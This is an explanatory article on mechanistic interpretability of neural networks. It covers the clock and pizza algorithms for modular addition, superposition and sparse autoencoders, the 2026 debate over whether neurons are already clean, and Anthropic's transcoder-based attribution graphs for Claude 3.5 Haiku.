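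The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Modulo 5, the points for 3 and 4 are at 216 and 288 degrees, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 252 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 504, the sum of the original two angles. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 5 as 3 and 4. Their points are at 0 and 144 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 72 degrees, directly opposite 252, and doubling gives 144, which is 504 less a full turn. All pairs with the same sum modulo 5 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle sends both halves of the line to the same direction. The network needs only addition to average the points and absolute values to double the angle, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

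The procedure has a weak spot. When two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums differ. The formula for the logits shows this as an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the procedures apart. When they reduced the embedding of the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits, against 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because each circle does well on some differences where the others do poorly. When they did the same to a network with ordinary attention,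 its accuracy did not depend on the difference, and three circles were enough for 100%.

Both networks answer every question correctly when intact. A researcher who saw only the answers, or who assumed that the published explanation of one network applied to the other, would have had no reason to suspect a second procedure.

The pizza algorithm suggested how a layer of neurons could work without true multiplication. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained the mechanism for still simpler networks, which have no attention and add the two inputs directly. In their main example, with modulus 23, each of the 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency. Each neuron's output wave is shifted by twice as much as its input wave, which produces the doubling. The neurons of each frequency have shifts spread evenly around the circle, so most of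 the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up their outputs.

ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + |x|)$. The straight-line halves cancel too. He and colleagues checked this by swapping the function inside a trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but fell to about 4%, or chance level, with $x$ or $x^3$. A square contains the missing product, since $(u+v)^2 = u^2 + 2uv + v^2$.

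The cancellation is not quite complete. In the idealised mathematical version, two false peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, these are at 1 and 3. This is a satisfying answer to the question the first account left open, but it applies to a different family of networks. Yip and colleagues also studied pizza networks when they went on to bound the neuron layer's error without trying every input.

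### One network, a family, or a level of description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

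A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the network can get a similar effect with waves. At $k = 14$, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 24 are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron that is active over one arc responds to an evenly spaced set of numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set that includes the right answer, and only the right answer scores high at every frequency.

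They tested the idea on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. They also proved that a network needs only on the order of $\log n$ frequencies for modulus $n$ to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, and the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate. The exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, which learns all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies. They do not know why an embedding makes the difference, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

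In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers examined the inputs to neurons in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs for one frequency formed the pizza's filled disc, not the clock's circle. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, does not occur naturally in practice.

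Yet *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks that score between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure from *The Clock and the Pizza*, where anything below 0.6 counts as a pizza. These results need not conflict, because the measure concerns the logits, while the disc appears in the inputs to the neurons. A network can start from midpoints and correct the weak spots later. Yip and colleagues found pizza networks that make this correction with extra waves at twice each key frequency, which makes their logits look more like a clock's.

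The finding about the procedure therefore applies more widely than the list of frequencies. The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 describe one network. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights, they found the same procedure with three or four frequencies in each, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another.

Many networks arrange the numbers in circles, though how many depends on the test. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies. Using a strict measure, Zhong and colleagues counted only 34% of their one-layer transformers as circular, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and nobody has explained those networks in the same detail.

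The approximate remainder theorem covers both the clock and the pizza because it leaves out how a network combines $a$ and $b$. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict which sums will go wrong if only one circle is left, and these differ between the two procedures. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm therefore depends on what one wants to predict. The theorem is still useful for knowing what to look for in a new network. Circles appear even in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which, according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), adds numbers, months and weekdays with one mechanism made of circles with periods from 2 to 100.

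## Reading what activations represent

Nanda and colleagues knew that their network added numbers, so they could guess that they should look for waves. Nobody has a list of what a language model needs to represent. Researchers have to decide which activations to read together before they can read what those activations represent.

### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

The obvious unit to interpret is the single neuron. Barez and colleagues recall that in 2015 and 2016 researchers inspected the neurons of early language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Other neurons are harder to interpret. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* mentions one in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated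 things.

Another option is to read a direction, which combines many neurons. A second post from the same blog, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, uses the example of a model with three neurons, whose average activations on texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction in a three-dimensional space. To read a new activation along it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. An activation of (0.4, 0.9, 0.2) gives 0.39, compared with 0.76 for the average cat text. This method is a simple linear probe, and it works only for concepts that somebody has thought of in advance.

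Principal components avoid that restriction. They are the directions along which a network's activations vary most, and they can be computed without labels. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared them with neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons on two measures, and people in a user study found them easier to understand. But principal components are all at right angles to one another, so there can't be more of them than the activations have dimensions.

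Directions are the only sensible unit of analysis in the residual stream, because the stream can be rotated without changing the model's output. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* credits this hypothesis with much of the success of simple probes. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes some concepts that lie along curves instead, such as the years in history.

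The third option is a learned dictionary, a list of directions that may far outnumber the neurons. Researchers started building these dictionaries because they suspected that models represent more features than they have dimensions.

### Three features in two dimensions

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to represent every concept independently. In the second blog post's example, neurons 1 and 2 fire together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread", so each neuron responds to two unrelated concepts. Adding the first two activations, subtracting the third and halving the result gives the strength of "cat", even when all three concepts are present. Three neurons can represent three independent quantities, and these look mixed only because the researcher is reading the activations one neuron at a time.

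In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The smallest interesting case is a plane with three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The activation is the sum of the active features' vectors. The network reads each feature the same way the cat probe does, and a ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

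| Active features | Activation | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. When two features are active, each reads 0.5, so the output shows the right pair at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

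Whether the triangle is better than dropping a feature depends on how often features are active at the same time. Suppose each feature is active one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The squared error then averages about 0.00015. If the network instead gave two of the features a dimension each and always read the third as zero, the average would be 0.01, about 66 times as much. But if each feature were active half the time, the triangle would do slightly worse than dropping a feature, with an average error of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

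Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks packed in more of them, for example by arranging five features in a plane as the corners of a pentagon. This packing is even more useful in large models, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

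The broader idea that a network can spread a concept over many units goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. *Toy Models of Superposition* added a reason for networks to overlap their features and showed that ordinary training can produce the overlap. This made superposition a natural explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars, but experiments on toy networks could not confirm it.

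### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model stores its features in superposition, reading them requires finding the overlapping directions from the activations alone. Researchers train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to do this. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace this approach to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

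Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector $x$ at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The SAE's encoder turns $x$ into one number for each dictionary entry:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

There may be thousands or millions of entries, but most of the numbers in $f$ should be zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the others:

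$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one entry. Training adjusts the SAE's weights, and leaves the language model's alone, to make the following loss small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the entries in $f$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ must have length 1. Otherwise, halving every entry in $f$ and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

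Without the penalty, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions could reproduce every activation perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. But the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions from the triangle and only feature 1 is active. If the SAE uses the first entry at strength $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, $f$ is 0.9 instead of 1. Some later SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries.

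The encoder is also limited because it has only one layer. In the triangle, no choice of its weights gives the correct activations both for each feature alone and for each pair. An SAE may therefore contain the correct directions and still compute their activations incorrectly.

The entries come without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. Nobody has to look at the model's weights at any stage, so the resulting feature-level account is only as good as the passages and the description.

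### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, one of which seemed to represent God. The next year they applied it to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with a dictionary of up to 34 million features. One feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, boosting it made the model mention the bridge in its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the change. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of representations did not explain all of the model's computation or show that safety had improved.

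In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4, using the rule that keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Neither dictionary reproduced the activations completely. The number of entries also doesn't measure how many features a model has, because researchers choose the dictionary's size before training.

Enthusiasm had faded by 2025. *Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that teams who mapped the same model got different results, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. An entry that researchers had labelled "God" might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. In practical work such as lie detection, the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods. AxBench, a benchmark for steering (changing a model's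 behaviour by altering its activations), is subtitled *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*.

Training SAEs on transformers with random weights exposed a more basic problem. Such a transformer has learned nothing, yet its dictionary often scores much like a trained model's on the common summary metrics. Text is highly structured, and some of that structure remains after multiplication by random weights. A dictionary entry that responds reliably to one kind of word may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model learned to compute.

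SAEs are still widely used. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse these dictionaries, lists recent ones for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, as well as a set from Alibaba for its own Qwen models. SAEs seem most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, since someone who already has a concept in mind and examples of it can train a probe instead. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model, with one kind of dictionary for the residual stream and another method for attention. He considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable.

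Others had also begun to look at neurons again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries, so explaining a behaviour with neurons does not take a longer list of parts than explaining it with an SAE dictionary. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs inside the MLP, though a short list of neurons is of limited use if nobody can say what each one responds to.

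### The dispute over clean neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He co-wrote the 2020 paper on the neuron that responds to cats and cars, and in 2023 he started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically. He now thinks that he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition.

The neuron, 4e:55, is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Cammarata argues that it responds to a V shape, found both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases make the reinterpretation persuasive because they show that the V shape also covers objects that are neither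 cats nor cars and excludes an animal's face of the wrong shape. A shared property found afterwards would otherwise prove little, since almost any two things have something in common.

He revised the essay on 30 October, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. He clarifies in the new version that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron is simply a V detector.

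Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts with one concept, then extends to related concepts, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in them. Superposition would group unrelated things that rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalisation groups things that the network treats as related.

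The web address example is more reassuring than the "iy" example. The decoded addresses show that the neuron responded to one thing all along, which people had failed to recognise. The "iy" neuron's history makes sense, but nobody could have predicted "do it yourself" from "iy", and someone who sees the neuron fire still does not know which of the two is in the text. Knowing why a neuron's meanings ended up together is therefore not enough to use it as a readout.

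The percentages in the essay attracted the most attention, and it is tempting to read them as progress on a single scale.

| Count | What was examined | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Can GPT-4 predict the activations from a short description? | 1.7% |
| 2026 | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | Does the neuron have one main meaning? | About 70% |
| 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Does the pole have one main job, possibly with small related offshoots? | Roughly 90% |

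In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from examples, then predicted from the description alone how active the neuron would be on each token. The 1.7% are the neurons for which these predictions scored above 0.7, meaning they accounted for roughly half of the variation in the activations. A neuron could fail because it responded to a mix of unrelated things, because the description was poor, or because GPT-4 was bad at applying a good description. To pass the 2026 test, a neuron only needs a main meaning that somebody working with modern AI tools can find. A neuron with one obvious meaning and plenty of unexplained weak activity would therefore pass the 2026 test but fail the 2023 one.

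The Qwen3-32B figure also counts poles rather than whole neurons. A neuron in a gated MLP can be positive or negative, and each of these sides is a pole. A neuron whose positive side responds to cooking and whose negative side responds to tax law would therefore count as two poles with one job each. In the same preliminary audit, about 7% of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand 2–4%. The 70% figure comes from a random sample of 500, so its margin of error is only about four percentage points. The main uncertainty is how much of a neuron's activity the main meaning has to cover.

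Automatic descriptions had improved well before the essay. In 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, generated descriptions for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These averaged 0.61 on Transluce's automated quality measures, compared with 0.55 for human-written descriptions. These averages cannot be compared with the share of neurons above a threshold. But if careful human descriptions score only 0.55, better labelling alone may not solve the problem. Either many neurons cannot be described briefly or the measures underrate good descriptions.

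Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his two main reasons. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata partly anticipates this in the essay. He recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and suggests that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer. That is fair when a better description exists and makes correct predictions, as with the V shape. But if the same argument were applied to every case, no result could count against the theory.

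Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the objection is the more serious one, because it would hold even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an otherwise hopeful commentary, likewise warns that Cammarata could be right about his breakthrough but misunderstand what it means.

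Clean neurons would not get rid of superposition either. The 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. With 112 neurons per dimension, their output directions have to overlap, whatever each neuron responds to. Even if Cammarata is right about the MLPs, researchers would still need some way to separate what the neurons add to the stream.

Curt Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. It reports descriptions that predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire. This test is closer to the 2023 test than to the audits, since the descriptions are used to make predictions. The significance of the 95% figure depends on the mix of test cases, because if a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, always predicting that it won't fire will be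 right 99.9% of the time.

### What it takes to say that a unit represents something

The follow-up describes one neuron as firing on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the phrase refers to the very rich. This description is exact enough to test easily, since the neuron should not fire on "1% milk" or on a sentence about a 1% rise in sales. A unit is specific to a concept if it is inactive when the concept is absent, and near misses like these are the useful tests. The supposed God feature was not specific, because it also activated on awe-inspiring texts that had nothing to do with God. Random texts would rarely have revealed this problem, because few of them are close enough to the concept.

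A unit can look specific to one concept if researchers examine only its strongest activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens about cats and 0.2 on 20,000 tokens about other things. Its top 100 examples are all about cats, but its strong activations sum to 1,000 and its weak ones to 4,000. Because a neuron's output is proportional to its activation, four-fifths of this neuron's total output would fall outside the description "cats". The strongest activations alone don't show whether the weak ones are noise that later layers ignore or a second use of the neuron.

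Averaging a neuron's activations can hide how they are distributed across a passage. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) measures a neuron's activation for a passage as its mean over all the tokens, so a neuron that reaches 10 on one token out of a hundred and 0 on the rest gets the same score as one that stays at 0.1 throughout. This may be reasonable for studying narrative, which extends over a whole passage, but it would be a poor way to identify a neuron that responds to percent signs.

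A unit may track a concept perfectly but play no part in what the model does with it. To test for this, the same paper sets only the activations of its chosen neurons to zero, at every token except the first, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If the output changes as expected from the neurons' description, the model was probably using them for something related. If nothing changes, the neurons may still matter, because other units may do the same job.

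Boosting a unit is weaker evidence about its normal role. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. So many neurons are unlikely to represent an identity. A large push can give later layers inputs unlike any from training, which may produce a strange answer whatever the neuron normally does. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is better evidence because the change in behaviour matched what the feature already responded to.

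*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B partly by the effect of removing them. For each group, a language model receives up to 100 text excerpts, with the actual next token and the three most likely predictions before and after the group's removal. The language model then describes what the group does, what kind of text it works on and how removing it changes the prediction. This ties the label to the neurons' effect on predictions, but only at the positions in the text where the researchers tested them.

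## Tracing how features produce an output

Just before a language model writes "Austin", a dictionary for one of its layers may show that a feature for Texas is active. It doesn't show what activated the feature or how the feature led to the word. Removing the feature can show that it mattered, but not the steps in between. To find those steps, researchers have to connect features in one layer to features in later layers, which the MLPs between them make difficult.

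SAEs do not help much with tracing features through an MLP. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on a later feature depends on everything else those neurons receive. According to *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, researchers who try this either get a circuit too large to handle or fail to separate what the model does on one input from what it does in general. The paper instead uses a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the MLP. While an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, using many more units than the MLP has neurons, with only a few active at a time.

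### A readable substitute for the MLPs

Anthropic developed this idea into a method for tracing a model's whole computation on a prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Their transcoders are "cross-layer", which means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features there have the activations

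$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell),$$

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what all features so far write there:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

As with an SAE, training balances the squared error against a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active features per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the research model, the figures were 10 million, 88 and 11.5%.

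Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the research model's replacement on passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases. Small errors in early layers can compound because they change the inputs to later layers.

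The team therefore corrects the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate as a constant, called the error term. They also fix the attention shares, and the numbers that layer normalisation divides by, at their values in the original run. This "local replacement model" has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The match is no evidence that the transcoder's estimates are accurate, because a transcoder that always output zero would match just as well once the error terms supplied the MLPs' entire output.

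The substitute is also larger than the model it is used to explain. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2.6 billion weights, would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations over a billion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight and token, that implies roughly 63 billion weights. Researchers can trace computation through the transcoder's weights because only a small part of the transcoder is active at once, but this leaves the weights of the original MLPs uninterpreted.

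### How much one feature contributes to another

Once the attention shares and divisors are constants, the path between two features involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_\ell\, W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

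Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ covers all routes from layer $\ell$ to the target through the residual stream and the attention heads. If the features are at the same position and no head connects them, $J_\ell$ leaves the source's vector unchanged. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this kind of linearity to find and evaluate a circuit with one forward and one backward pass.

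Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and a feature that promotes the word "Austin" reads the direction (1, 2).

| Source | Activation | Vector reaching the target, per unit of activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, same position | 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 6 |
| Capital, earlier position | 5 | 0.3 × (1, 0.5) | 0.6 | 3 |
| Another state, same position | 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 |
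| Error term | | | | 1 |

The Texas feature might write (0.5, 0) at one layer and (0, 0.5) at the next, and the formula adds the two. The capital feature is at an earlier position, and its vector arrives through a head that gives that position a share of 0.3. For simplicity, the head only multiplies the vector by that share. The contributions add up to 8. If the target's threshold is 3, its activation is 8, but without Texas the sum would be 2 and the target would be inactive.

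This prediction assumes that removing Texas changes nothing else in the table. In the original model, removing Texas might also change the attention share from 0.3 and the error from 1. Nobody can trace the error term further back, because it is a constant with no inputs.

An attribution graph puts all such contributions on one prompt into a diagram. The tokens, active features, error terms and likely outputs are its nodes, and the contributions are its edges. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They turn the contributions to each node into shares that sum to one, ignoring signs, and collect the shares in a matrix $A$. The matrix

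$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

then gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the edges.

Smaller graphs have lower completeness scores, which measure how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. On a prompt asking for the acronym of an invented security group, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, since none of the automated methods they tried was good enough. The diagrams in the published case studies show these groups.

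### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

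The graph contains both an indirect route and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect route, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas, which contribute to features that promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" contribute to a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, and this group also contributes to the "Austin" features. In the direct route, the Dallas features have positive connections straight to the "Austin" features.

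To test whether Haiku itself works this way, the researchers changed the features' activations in the original model. They inhibited a group of features by setting each one's activation to a negative multiple of its normal value.

| Intervention in Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
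| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. This swap is the most convincing of the four tests, because a crude disturbance could easily stop the model from outputting "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it output the capital of California. It shows that Haiku can use a representation of a state to produce the name of its capital. The swap does not measure how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer.

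The weakening of "Texas" is limited evidence for the graph, because the intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer and the attention shares fixed throughout, which makes the graph's direct effects almost certain to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. However, Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually try several layers for an intervention and use the one with the largest effect. They often have to push features well below zero to change the output, and suspect this is because their features capture the mechanism only in part.

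### Adding 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph splits into parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply was the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

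The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. Such intermediate features are necessary because a neuron or transcoder feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" received $f(a) + g(b)$ for the numbers $a$ and $b$. To be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would need $f(1)+g(4)$ and $f(2)+g(3)$ to be above the threshold. But

$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)],$$

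so at least one of the pairs on the right must be above it too, and the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect a sum in general in a single step.

The interventions mostly supported the two paths. Inhibiting the features for a final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9. Inhibiting the features for a final 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

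Lindsey and colleagues found better evidence outside arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Creel worried that an explanation of one path through a program may not help with the next. Here, a feature identified on one prompt had the same role in a very different text.

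Addition is unusually easy to study because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, so researchers can plot each feature's activation on all of them. When they relied on ordinary text examples, they made several mistakes, such as mistaking the 6-and-9 feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. They ask how much worse their labels must be for dozens of slightly different features related to refusing requests, for which nobody can draw up a complete table.

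The choice of units also affects the form of the explanation. Other researchers have described addition in language models in terms of waves, much like the clock procedure in small networks. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They concede that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some roughly periodic ones may be artefacts.

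### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

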